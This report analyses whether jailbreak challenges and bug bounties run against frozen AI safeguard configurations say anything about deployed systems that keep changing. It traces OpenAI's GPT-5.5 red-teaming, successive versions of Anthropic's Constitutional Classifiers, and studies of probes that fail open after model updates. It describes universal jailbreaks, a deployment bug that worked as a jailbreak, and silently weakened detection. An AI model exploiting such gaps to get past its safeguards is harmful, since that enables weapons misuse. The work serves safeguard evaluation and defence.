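# Do jailbreak-challenge results on a frozen system apply to AI safeguards that keep changing?

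## The tested system, the deployed system and the inference between them

Companies that offer large AI models to the public try to stop people from using them for serious harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. They train the model to refuse harmful requests and add filters and account rules. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. To learn how hard jailbreaks are to find, developers invite outsiders to attack their systems, often for prize money, and cite the results as evidence that the safeguards are robust. But the outsiders attack one version of a system, and developers keep making changes. They retrain the model, block newly reported jailbreaks, relax filters that get in the way of legitimate customers, and put the same model into several products. It is unclear how much of the evidence still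 applies after those changes.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. The accompanying *GPT-5.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes campaigns in which expert red-teamers (people who attack a system with its owner's permission) tried to get past the model's biology and cybersecurity safeguards. In what OpenAI calls the "final launch configuration", the safeguards blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from those campaigns. The card also says that OpenAI expected to keep refining its safeguards and that its thresholds for acting against accounts would keep evolving, so someone who opens GPT-5.5 in June may well be using a different system from the one described in April. OpenAI (2026) later announced that its bounty for biology jailbreaks would cover only GPT-5.6 after 27 July, so by August the model under test has changed too. What can a user in June or August infer from the April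 result?

In the biology tests, that result depended on a separate filter, which caught the failures when red-teamers got the model itself to fail. The cyber campaigns ran across several versions of the safeguards, and OpenAI used them to confirm that later versions held up better against attacks it had already seen. The result therefore covers the jailbreaks those campaigns found, and is weaker evidence about a new jailbreak built against the launch version. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which attacked the cyber safeguards separately, was unable to verify the final version.

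In this report, a configuration is one exact combination of model version, filters, blocking thresholds, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), routing and account rules. The tested configuration is the one that participants or evaluators attacked, and the deployed configuration is the one that serves a given user on a given day. Developers use the word in much the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as "two configurations" of a single model with different levels of safeguards.

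### The layers of a safeguard stack

A model's safeguard stack is all the layers that limit its misuse. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5's stack most fully for cybersecurity. The innermost layer is refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down requests that clearly enable unauthorised or destructive acts, such as deploying malware or stealing credentials. Two automated monitors outside the model check the conversation. The first is a fast classifier. Classifiers are separate systems that read requests or answers and block or flag those they score as harmful, but this one only decides whether an exchange concerns cybersecurity. If it does, the exchange goes to the second monitor, a "safety reasoner", which places the model's answer in a taxonomy of cyber threats and blocks it if it belongs to a high-risk class. This presumably saves money, since the cheaper monitor processes every exchange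 and the more expensive one only a fraction. However, the second monitor never checks a cybersecurity exchange that the first has wrongly classified as unrelated.

The remaining layers apply to users rather than single answers. When an account crosses a set level of cyber risk, OpenAI may send it to automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. The company can then add monitoring, move the account to stricter blocking, or ban it. The Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives verified security professionals more permissive versions of the same capabilities. Two customers using GPT-5.5 at the same time can therefore face different sets of safeguards.

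The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards by purpose. System safeguards keep people with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, access safeguards keep dangerous people off it, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. Maintenance safeguards are easy to forget when reading a challenge result, because they consist of changes. The usual example is a patch, which a developer makes to block a reported jailbreak.

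One layer of safeguards can stop an attack that another misses. In the biology campaigns, attackers got past the refusal training but the classifier still stopped them, so the result applies to the combination, and a change to either part could alter it. Yet evaluators often test with some layers missing, sometimes for good reasons. OpenAI's estimates of how often GPT-5.5 produces disallowed content cover the model alone, and the company expects lower rates in the real product, where the other layers also operate. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) deliberately leaves account bans out of its main test, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks and the results become noisy. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in its setting.) The paper's hypothetical developer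 instead tells the red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty, which it estimates from a separate test of how hard bans are to evade.

### Challenges, bounties and the frozen target

Ordinary safety tests are not enough to measure how well a system resists jailbreaks, which requires people or programs that try to get around its safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats baseline safety and jailbreak robustness as separate properties, because two systems can respond equally well to plainly worded harmful questions and still differ greatly in how easily their safeguards can be bypassed.

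A jailbreak challenge is a contest with a set target, a set list of forbidden questions and usually a closing date. A bounty offers payment to anyone eligible who reports a working jailbreak, and it may stay open for months. In practice the two overlap. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that would get answers to five biology questions, each time from a fresh chat and without triggering moderation. Participants had to apply, and the only target was GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, one of OpenAI's products.

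Both formats usually ask for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across most or all harmful requests in a domain, because someone planning a serious attack needs many answers and would otherwise have to find a new trick for each question. Clymer and colleagues define the term strictly, as a way of rewriting any question, automatically or with trivial human effort, that gets the response unrestricted access would have given. Contest judges have to decide less clear-cut cases. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public demo in which the judges called one winning method borderline because its finder had to feed in parts of one answer and rework the method for some of the other questions.

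Anthropic's demo is also the clearest example of a frozen target. For the week it ran, in February 2025, the company did not change the classifiers, so that participants could look for jailbreaks in that specific set. Organisers freeze the target partly because attempts are comparable, and thousands of hours of effort add up to one measurement, only if everyone attacks the same system. For the same reason, FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four leading models from different companies under identical conditions for the ranking it published in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Freezing the target also keeps prize competitions fair. Anthropic promised $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak, and a patch halfway through would have penalised whoever was closest to finishing. Finally, engineers have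 to rerun an attack to find out why it worked, and if the classifiers have changed in the meantime, they cannot tell whether a rerun failed because of the change or by chance.

Naming a model in a challenge's rules does not freeze the safeguards around it. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) covered only ChatGPT agent, and its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) covered only GPT-5. In both invitations, OpenAI said it was "actively working to further strengthen" the protections on the model. A model can keep the same name for months while the classifiers and thresholds around it change, in which case submissions from the first and eighth weeks are attacks on different configurations.

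A true freeze switches off the maintenance layer. Clymer and colleagues propose a compromise in which the developer keeps patching during the test. In their example, the deployed system gets a patch every 24 hours, while the tested system gets one every 24 hours or after every three harmful requests that a red-teamer gets through, whichever comes first. Without the three-request rule, a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get through the entire list of questions before the first patch, whereas a real attacker, on their account, has no use for more than three answers a day. They call the change conservative, but that depends on the figure of three, which is an expert judgement. If real attackers could use ten answers a day, the test would make the product look safer than it is.

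### The inference

Written out, the step from a challenge to a product looks like this:

1. The challenge result describes the configuration that participants attacked.
2. Retraining the model since then has not weakened its safeguards.
3. Changes to the surrounding safeguards since then have not weakened them.
4. The product wraps the model in the same way as the challenge did.
5. Therefore, the deployed configuration is about as robust as the result suggests.

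The safety case by Clymer and colleagues relies on much the same assumptions. It claims that the evaluated safeguards are a "conservative proxy", meaning no harder to break than the deployed ones, and that the safeguards will stay in place and effective for as long as the product is offered.

Call the difference in robustness between the deployed and the tested configuration the gap. It has a sign. Let R be some measure of robustness, for instance the hours an expert needs on average to find a universal jailbreak, and let it depend on the model M, the safeguards S and the product wrapping P. With primes for the deployed versions, the gap is R(M′, S′, P′) − R(M, S, P), and it splits exactly into three steps:

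gap = (R(M′, S, P) − R(M, S, P)) + (R(M′, S′, P) − R(M′, S, P)) + (R(M′, S′, P′) − R(M′, S′, P))

Under premises 2 and 3, the first and second steps are not negative, and under premise 4 the third is zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tested configuration takes 40 hours to break. Retraining lowers this to 25 hours, a round of patches raises it to 60, and putting the model into a product that lacks one of the classifiers lowers it to 10. The gap is minus 30 hours. Had the company stopped after the patches, the gap would have been plus 20 hours, even though premise 2 was false. So the conclusion can be true despite a false premise if another change makes up for it. If all the premises are true, production is at least as robust as the tested system, and possibly much more so. The second step measures the new safeguards on the new model. Classifiers that worked well with the old model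 may work less well with its successor, and testing each part alone would miss that.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The figure compares separate releases and holds only for certain kinds of request, so it provides little evidence of how much a typical update changes robustness. But it is a reason to doubt that robustness stays roughly constant from one release to the next.

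Premise 1 looks trivial, and when people get it wrong, it is usually because they credit a result to "GPT-5.5" rather than to the configuration that was tested. Even a fixed system may not have a single level of robustness, since *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) suggests that a test in one operating state can miss weaknesses that appear in others.

Premise 2 can fail before a product is released. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates biological risks, examined two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April. OpenAI notes that these "differ slightly from the deployed model", and SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the deployed version. It mainly measured what the model knew, with the biology filters off, and did not systematically test resistance to jailbreaks. Refusal behavior can also change from one model to the next. On a deliberately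 difficult set of cyber conversations drawn from real use, GPT-5.5 complied with OpenAI's policy 92.8% of the time, compared with 96.4% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, after OpenAI had adjusted its training partly to reduce unnecessary refusals. On a synthetic set, the two models scored almost the same. These results don't show that GPT-5.5's full set of safeguards was weaker, because the monitors also changed.

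Developers have reasons both to tighten and to loosen their safeguards, so premise 3 is hard to judge from outside. They tighten them with patches and loosen them in response to complaints about blocked work, which are often fair. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* warns that some developers may resist attacks by training a system to recognise the marks of a jailbreak and reject the prompt even when it is harmless. No participant broke Anthropic's first prototype classifiers with a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the company prepared a different version for use.

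On premise 4, a prize for breaking GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop yields evidence about Codex Desktop, and applying that evidence to other products needs an argument. OpenAI openly makes this kind of inference when it treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same model with more computation per answer, though it tests Pro separately where it thinks the difference could matter. The premise can also fail because of simple mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which covers a later generation of Anthropic's classifiers, reports that infrastructure bugs worked as jailbreaks. It recommends end-to-end testing across deployment environments, since an error in installing a classifier can defeat even a perfect one.

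How good the challenge participants were is a separate question from this argument, and it would matter even if the developer never changed a line of code. If weak or bored participants find nothing, the result is a poor measurement of R, and it is an equally poor measurement of the product when the gap is zero. Clymer and colleagues therefore make it a separate claim that the red team must be more competent on average than the novices it stands in for, with comparable resources and a real incentive to succeed. Attackers also improve after a test ends. The AI Security Institute's guidance on when to test again lists significant changes to the system and outside developments, such as new methods of getting round safeguards, as separate triggers.

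Anthropic named two differences between its demo and real conditions, and only the second affects the gap between the tested and deployed systems. The first was that participants had an automatic grader to tell them whether an answer was good enough, which helped them and which a real attacker would lack. The second was that in production Anthropic could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and update the classifiers in response, which would make the deployed system stronger than the tested one. If Anthropic had deployed the demo's exact system without such monitoring, there would have been no gap, but an attacker without the grader would still have had a harder time than the participants did, at least until someone published a better method.

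## Anthropic's classifier challenges: which version produced which result

The first premise, that a result describes the configuration participants attacked, is easy to violate when a developer has tested many versions of one safeguard. Anthropic has published results for at least seven versions of the classifiers behind its February 2025 demo, and some summaries, including Anthropic's own, combine the figures as if they came from one system.

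Anthropic calls the safeguard Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules that permit some content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbid other content, such as help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training generates example requests and answers to fit the rules. Anthropic creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, among other methods, then trains other language models on them to tell harmful text from harmless. In the original design, one classifier checked the request and another scored the answer as it was generated, stopping it if the score passed a threshold. Anthropic can make classifiers for a new topic by rewriting the rules, which is one reason there are so many versions.

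### The prototype and the private bounty

The prototype used classifiers made from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet, under rules covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, a bounty platform, according to the research paper behind its announcement (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025). Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 per report. About 183 were active, defined as sending at least 15 queries and triggering the classifiers at least three times. From usage logs, the researchers estimated the total effort at a mean of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and the often-quoted "over 3,000 hours" is the bottom of that range.

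An answer counted if it contained at least half as much of the expected detail as a typical answer from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports met that standard on all ten questions, though nine met it on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the model without safeguards typically gives, no report met the standard on more than five questions.

One participant's report initially looked like a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to an installation error that let a little text through after the classifier had flagged it, and did not count it against the classifiers. That is reasonable for judging the classifiers, but the tested configuration included the error, so strictly speaking the participant did break that configuration. The "no universal jailbreak" result therefore describes the classifiers as Anthropic meant them to work.

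The prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic and was expensive to run. Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, so some of the prototype's resistance came from a threshold too low for any commercial product.

### The updated system and the synthetic test

Anthropic changed nearly everything for the next version. It built the classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, reset the thresholds, expanded the list of harmless content and narrowed the forbidden topics to chemical weapons. The classifiers now guarded the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

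The published results for this version come from automated tests. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts by combining known techniques, including some designed to get past classifiers. The classifiers reduced the success rate of these prompts from 86% to 4.4%. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more compute.

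These figures can't be compared directly with the bounty results because they come from a fixed list of prompts, while participants in the bounty could try something else when the classifier blocked them. Attacks also counted as successful more easily than in the bounty, since an answer had to cover only a quarter of the expected topics, at least two of them harmful. Anthropic nevertheless wrote in its announcement that the improved system had "a similar level of robustness" to the prototype.

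Sharma and colleagues came closest to a common test when they reran a tenth of the bounty prompts. The prototype let through about 0.5% of them. A further version, which combined the improved training with the prototype's broader rules, let through fewer while refusing about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. That is encouraging, but participants had written those prompts to beat the prototype. The researchers warn that the result may not be representative because nobody had attacked the newer version directly. The prompts were also weak. Even a model with no safety training gave sufficiently harmful answers to only about 16% of them, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers.

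### The public demo

Anthropic ran the demo from 3 to 10 February 2025. It identified the model only as "a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet" and said that the classifiers covered chemical weapons. That topic matches the updated system, so the demo probably used that system or a similar one, but Anthropic didn't confirm this in the announcement.

The classifiers stayed the same all week, but Anthropic added the cash prizes on the third day. The automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and about 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic later estimated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome in a rerun, and it regraded the work of the two people who had stopped one question short of finishing.

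The usual figure of 339 participants counts only those who passed at least one of the eight levels. They sent more than 300,000 messages over roughly 3,700 hours. In total, 13,960 users spent more than 10,000 hours on the demo. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic's judges accepted only one of their four methods as clearly universal.

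According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Anthropic gives these figures as evidence of how hard universal jailbreaks are to find, although by its own judges' count most of the four had not found one. The average also leaves out everyone who tried and failed. Dividing all 3,700 hours by four gives about 925 hours per success, which is too pessimistic about a skilled attacker, since many of those hours came from people who were much less good at this. But 50 hours is too optimistic about what the next skilled attacker should expect. (Here the optimism is the attacker's.)

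The answers participants obtained scored lower than an unguarded model's on seven of the eight questions. Anthropic suggests this is largely because people moved on as soon as they had a passing answer, so it isn't clear how much of the gap a patient attacker could have closed.

### The first released model, in May 2025

No released model had this protection until 22 May 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard. The standard is for models that might significantly help people with a basic scientific education make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic says in the safeguards report that the demo's classifiers "are not the classifiers deployed in production". The production classifiers were smaller, and Anthropic aimed for a lower false-positive rate. It warned that there was "no guarantee" the deployed system would be as robust as the demo's.

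The classifiers that launched with Opus 4 also covered a different topic from the demo. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says in a footnote that they initially covered only biological weapons, whereas all the questions in the week-long demo concerned chemical weapons. The model's own refusal training still applied to chemical weapons requests.

Better evidence about the launch came from another private bounty, which Anthropic ran in the weeks before it and announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). The bounty offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants attacked the classifiers Anthropic was preparing for the launch, but on an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. This bounty and other testing turned up what Anthropic calls "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", and the company says it had a remedy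 for each. The system at launch therefore differed from even the most similar one tested in its model, and perhaps also in fixes made after the test. After Opus 4 launched, Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty on that model.

### The redesign of January 2026

Sharma and colleagues had presented a 23.7% increase in computing and a 0.38 percentage point increase in refusals as compatible with deployment. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* said the same figures had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Sharma and colleagues were comparing the system with a prototype that refused nearly half of all traffic, while the later paper considered the cost of running classifiers on every conversation. It also described two kinds of attack that worked because the old design judged requests and answers separately.

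They therefore replaced the request classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads the request together with the answer as the model writes it. The new classifier roughly halved the rate of serious breaks but cost 50% more to run than the system it replaced. To cut the cost, they put a cheaper classifier in front, as OpenAI does for cybersecurity, and it passed about 10% of traffic to the expensive one. Because its flags only triggered this second check, they could accept many false alarms from it.

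In the final design, the screening is done by a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations instead of its text. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system decides on a weighted sum of the two raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

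The combination beat either part alone on recorded attacks, apparently because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

For each design, the researchers counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Participants found 13 in 695,000 queries against the last-generation system and one in 198,000 queries against the final design. The researchers describe the final design as the most robust they tested, which may well be true, but the evidence for the ranking is thin. If the final design had been as easy to break as the last-generation system, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 finds on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none (assuming that finds are independent). If it had been as easy to break as the exchange classifier, that chance would have been close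 to 50%. The bounty's terms had also changed, with larger top prizes and four new questions out of eight.

In the bounty on the two-stage system, no single jailbreak got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. But a footnote reports that experts working outside the bounty later found universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is another reason for caution about the final design, whose clean record comes from about 1,736 hours of work in the same sort of bounty.

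The table lists the versions in order. For the last four, compute use is relative to that of the last-generation system, which is set at 100. Some rows may describe the same system under different names.

| Version | Model it guarded | Test | Result | Refusals and cost | Deployed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Private bounty, 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, apart from one due to an installation error | About 44% of traffic; expensive to run | No |
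| Improved training, prototype's rules | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rerun of a sample of bounty prompts | Fewer successes than against the prototype | About 1.74% of traffic | No |
| Updated system | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 10,000 synthetic prompts | Success down from 86% to 4.4% | 0.38 points more refusals; 23.7% more computing | No |
| Demo, February 2025 | "A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet" | Public challenge, 339 participants, about 3,700 hours | Four cleared all levels, one with a universal jailbreak | No separate figures | No |
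| Launch classifiers, May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the bounty, Claude Opus 4 at launch | Private bounty | A small number of potentially effective jailbreaks | "Moderate" extra computing | Yes, on Claude Opus 4 |
| "Last generation" | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Bounty, 695,000 queries | 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, four of them universal | 0.073% of traffic; cost 100 | Ran on production traffic |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | Bounty, 226,000 queries | Two high-risk vulnerabilities, one of them universal | 0.038% of traffic; cost 150 | Ran on production traffic |
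| Two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | Bounty, 569,000 queries | Five high-risk vulnerabilities; outside experts found universal jailbreaks | 0.036% of traffic; cost 27.8 | Ran on production traffic |
| Final design with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Bounty, 198,000 queries, about 1,736 hours | One high-risk vulnerability, no universal jailbreak | 0.050% of traffic; cost 3.5 | Shadow deployment, December 2025 |

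In a shadow deployment, a system scores real traffic in the background, normally without blocking anything. In the main text, the researchers use that term only for the final design. They say in an appendix that all four refusal rates come from the first week after deployment to production traffic, so it is unclear which of the systems were blocking users' requests at the time.

### How summaries combine the versions

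The clearest example of mixing results from different versions is Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the redesign for general readers. It credits "the first generation of the classifiers" with cutting the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, describes a bug bounty in which participants found one universal jailbreak, and then gives the added compute (23.7%) and added refusals (0.38%). The percentages come from automated tests of the updated system. The single universal jailbreak fits only the public demo, since the private bounty on the prototype found none. A reader would assume that one system produced all these results, and would not learn that the prototype, which had the best record against human attackers, refused 44% of traffic.

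Anthropic also claims in the summary that the new design cut refusals by 87% compared with "the original classifiers system". That figure is correct if the baseline is the 0.38 percentage points measured in early 2025. But the last-generation system in the table refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so the drop from that system to the new design's 0.050% is about a third. The exchange classifier and the two-stage system both refused less than the final design. The summary also refers to "one month of deployment", whereas the researchers described a shadow deployment.

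The two abstracts of *Constitutional Classifiers++* use "production-grade" for different systems. In the abstract on the conference's poster page, it refers to the two-stage system, which used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier and refused 0.036% of traffic. In the abstract in the published proceedings, it refers to the design with the probe, which used 40 times less compute and refused 0.05%. Both abstracts report, in nearly the same words, that no attack got all eight answers in full detail. On the poster page, that claim is about the two-stage system, which outside experts broke.

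*Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic's public announcement for Claude Opus 4, describes the classifiers as trained on examples about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the footnote in the full report limits them to biological weapons at first. The results of the chemical weapons demo therefore may not apply to the product.

Press coverage of the demo overstated both the breach and the protection. The Decoder (2025) reported that someone had got past all the mechanisms "designed to protect Anthropic's AI model", which could suggest that a product had been breached, although these classifiers did not yet protect one. Its update also repeated a statement of 9 February that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic announced one four days later. MSPoweruser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore* implied in its headline that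 Claude models in general were protected, three months before any were. The article also presented the 4.4% figure and the 3,000-hour bounty as results for one method, although they came from two different systems.

### How much the shared method carries over

Anthropic cites the older tests because it developed the production classifiers "using a similar underlying methodology". I think this is a good argument that the next version made by the same method would probably keep at least some of the benefit, unless someone installed it badly. By Anthropic's own account, universal jailbreaks were widely accessible and easy for almost anyone to use when it wrote its level 3 standard. Against classifiers made by this method, the people who succeeded typically needed tens of hours: at least 33 in the demo, an average of 27 for the universal jailbreaks of the last-generation system, and 30 for the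 one serious break of the final design. That pattern held across different topics, guarded models and designs.

The argument is much weaker for any particular number. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers made by this method become more robust as their size and training data increase. The production classifiers in May 2025 were smaller than the demo's and had to block fewer harmless requests, which should make them easier to break. Better training data may have offset some or all of this, but nobody could have worked out the net effect from the demo.

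The later figures suggest that the warning about a weaker production system was justified. The last-generation system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* looks much like the one in the bounty before the Opus 4 launch, because it guarded the same model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and one of its two classifiers was smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Participants found four universal jailbreaks in it, compared with one in the demo and none in the prototype. The comparison is rough, because participants reported their own hours, the prizes were larger and the questions had changed, but the prototype's clean record did not carry over to this system.

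In the safeguards report, Anthropic based its case for Opus 4 on the older results together with automated tests and red-teaming of release candidates, the versions it was considering for launch. It listed the differences between the classifiers as the first limitation of the older results.

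## When the model is retrained beneath its safeguards

Anthropic ran its spring 2025 bounty on Claude Sonnet 3.7, so applying the result to Claude Opus 4 requires something like premise 2, that changing the model has not weakened its safeguards. How plausible this is depends on the safeguard. The model's refusals are part of the model, so any retraining can change them. A separate classifier that reads text gives the same request the same score whichever model is behind it, although a new model may write answers that are easier or harder to classify. Probes read the model's internal activations, so retraining the model can change their scores even if the probes themselves stay the same.

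### How a probe scores a request

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each of its layers, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, and these numbers are the activations. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied a simple probe that turns them into a score in four steps:

1. It takes the activations from one layer and averages them over the tokens, which leaves one list of numbers for the whole request (4,096 of them for the model Mistral 7B).
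2. It standardises each number by subtracting the average that number had across the probe's training prompts and dividing by its spread.
3. It multiplies each standardised number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. In symbols, the score is s = w·z + b.
4. It flags the request if s is at or above the threshold T.

Training on harmful and harmless prompts (3,200 in this study) adjusts the probe's weights to give harmful prompts high scores and harmless ones low scores. Companies use more elaborate probes, such as Anthropic's, which reads every layer while the model is still writing its answer. These probes also produce a score that the system compares with a threshold.

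To make the probe flag 1% of harmless prompts, a developer scores perhaps 1,000 harmless prompts that were not in the training set and sets T so that only the ten highest scores reach it. The developer uses no harmful prompts to set T, so the detection rate (the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags) follows from the chosen false-positive rate. T is noisy because it depends on only about ten of the 1,000 prompts. Shire and Kim repeated the procedure on 1,000 random divisions of their harmless prompts and averaged the results.

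Retraining changes the model's weights, so the same request produces different activations, but the probe still uses its old weights, averages and T. If the standardised activations of harmless prompts move by d on average, their mean score moves by w·d, which equals |w| × |d| × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the shift and the direction the probe measures. Most of the shift may not affect this score. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B (trained it further on a small dataset), the shifts were almost at right angles to the probe's direction, with a cosine of at most 0.06. But some shifts were so large that even this small component multiplied the number of false positives.

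### A worked example

Suppose that the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and spread (standard deviation) σ. The false-positive rate at a fixed threshold is then

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Before the update, let the mean be 0 and the spread 1. A threshold of 2.326 then flags 1% of harmless prompts. If the update raises the mean to 0.5 and the spread to 1.2, the threshold is only (2.326 − 0.5) / 1.2 = 1.52 spreads above the mean, and the probe flags 6.4% of harmless prompts. The two changes reinforce each other, since the higher mean alone would give 3.4% and the wider spread alone 2.6%.

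Scores can also fall. Suppose harmful prompts' scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 1, so that the probe catches about 75% of them at the threshold T = 2.326. If an update lowers every score by 0.3, detection drops to about 65%. The false-positive rate also drops, from 1% to about 0.4%, so fewer legitimate users complain and the update may look like an improvement.

The usual measure of a probe, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't detect either change. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Because it depends only on how the scores rank, it stays the same when an update shifts every score by the same amount or stretches every score by the same factor. In the second row of the table, the scores of harmful and harmless prompts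 undergo the same shift and stretch.

| | Harmless: mean, spread | Harmful: mean, spread | False positives at T = 2.326 | Detection at T = 2.326 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0, 1 | 3, 1 | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Scores rise and spread out | 0.5, 1.2 | 4.1, 1.2 | 6.4% | 93% | 0.983 |
| Every score falls by 0.3 | −0.3, 1 | 2.7, 1 | 0.4% | 65% | 0.983 |

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, already call regular AUROC unreliable at low false-positive rates and use a version that gives more weight to rates between 0.1% and 10%. Their version helps when choosing between probes, but it doesn't solve this problem because it also depends only on the ranking.

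A stricter target leads to a larger proportional error. With the same rise in mean and spread, a 5% target becomes 17%, which is 3.4 times too high, while a 0.1% target becomes about 1.5%, or 15 times too high. Real scores are unlikely to follow a normal curve that far into the tail, so the 1.5% estimate is only a rough guide. But developers do use targets this strict. Anthropic set its classifiers to a refusal rate of 0.1% on a public set of conversations when it compared them in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

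### Old probes on updated models

Shire and Kim looked for this effect in pairs of public models, each made up of an older model and its update. They trained a probe and set its threshold on the older model, then applied both unchanged to the newer one. They tested 16 updates, two of them also on a second set of prompts, for a total of 18 test cells. They say a probe "fails closed" if its false-positive rate at least doubles and "fails open" if the rate falls to half or less.

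In the first phase, the probe failed closed in eight of nine cells. Most of these updates turned a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant. The second phase covered nine further updates, which Shire and Kim chose by a rule fixed before they had any evaluation scores for that phase. In this phase, the probe failed closed in two cells, failed open in one and stayed between the limits in six.

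The share of harmless prompts that the probe flagged rose most when Mistral 7B went from base model to assistant, from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC fell by only 0.0058, from 0.9170 to 0.9112, and that was the largest change in any of the 18 cells. Detection rose from about 40% to 79%, and it rose in all ten cells where the probe failed closed. The probes in those cells had become stricter, which harmed legitimate users but made misuse harder.

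The one failure in the other direction is more worrying. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral 7B's assistant model, the probe's detection rate fell from 74% to 37%, and false positives fell to about a twentieth of their earlier level. AUROC barely moved (0.978 to 0.973). A developer who watched only AUROC and complaints from blocked users would have seen no problem, although the probe was now missing most harmful prompts. Shire and Kim rightly say that one case doesn't support a general conclusion.

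The second phase is more relevant to someone judging a deployed product, because companies rarely launch a chat product on a base model and later convert that model into an assistant. Eight of the nine updates in that phase started from a model that was already an assistant, and two of the eight crossed a limit, one in each direction. Both were among the study's four new version releases. The other four updates were later steps in the training of two research models, and none of them changed the false-positive rate by more than about a quarter. Perhaps small updates usually do little and new versions are unpredictable, but the numbers are tiny. The phases also differed in how the probe read the prompts, so Shire and Kim do not attribute the difference in results to the kind of update.

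Whether the probe fails open or closed can also depend on which activations it uses. In a variant of the second phase, Shire and Kim used the activations at the last position of the prompt instead of averaging over the user's message, and chose the layer again. The probe then failed open on both the Llama 3 to 3.1 and Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 updates. In the main results, it had failed closed on the Llama update and stayed within the limits on the Qwen update.

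An average rate can also hide a problem for particular users. When Microsoft updated Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the overall false-positive rate rose by a factor of only about 1.2, but the probe flagged more than twice as many harmless prompts that sound dangerous, which chemists and security researchers presumably write often.

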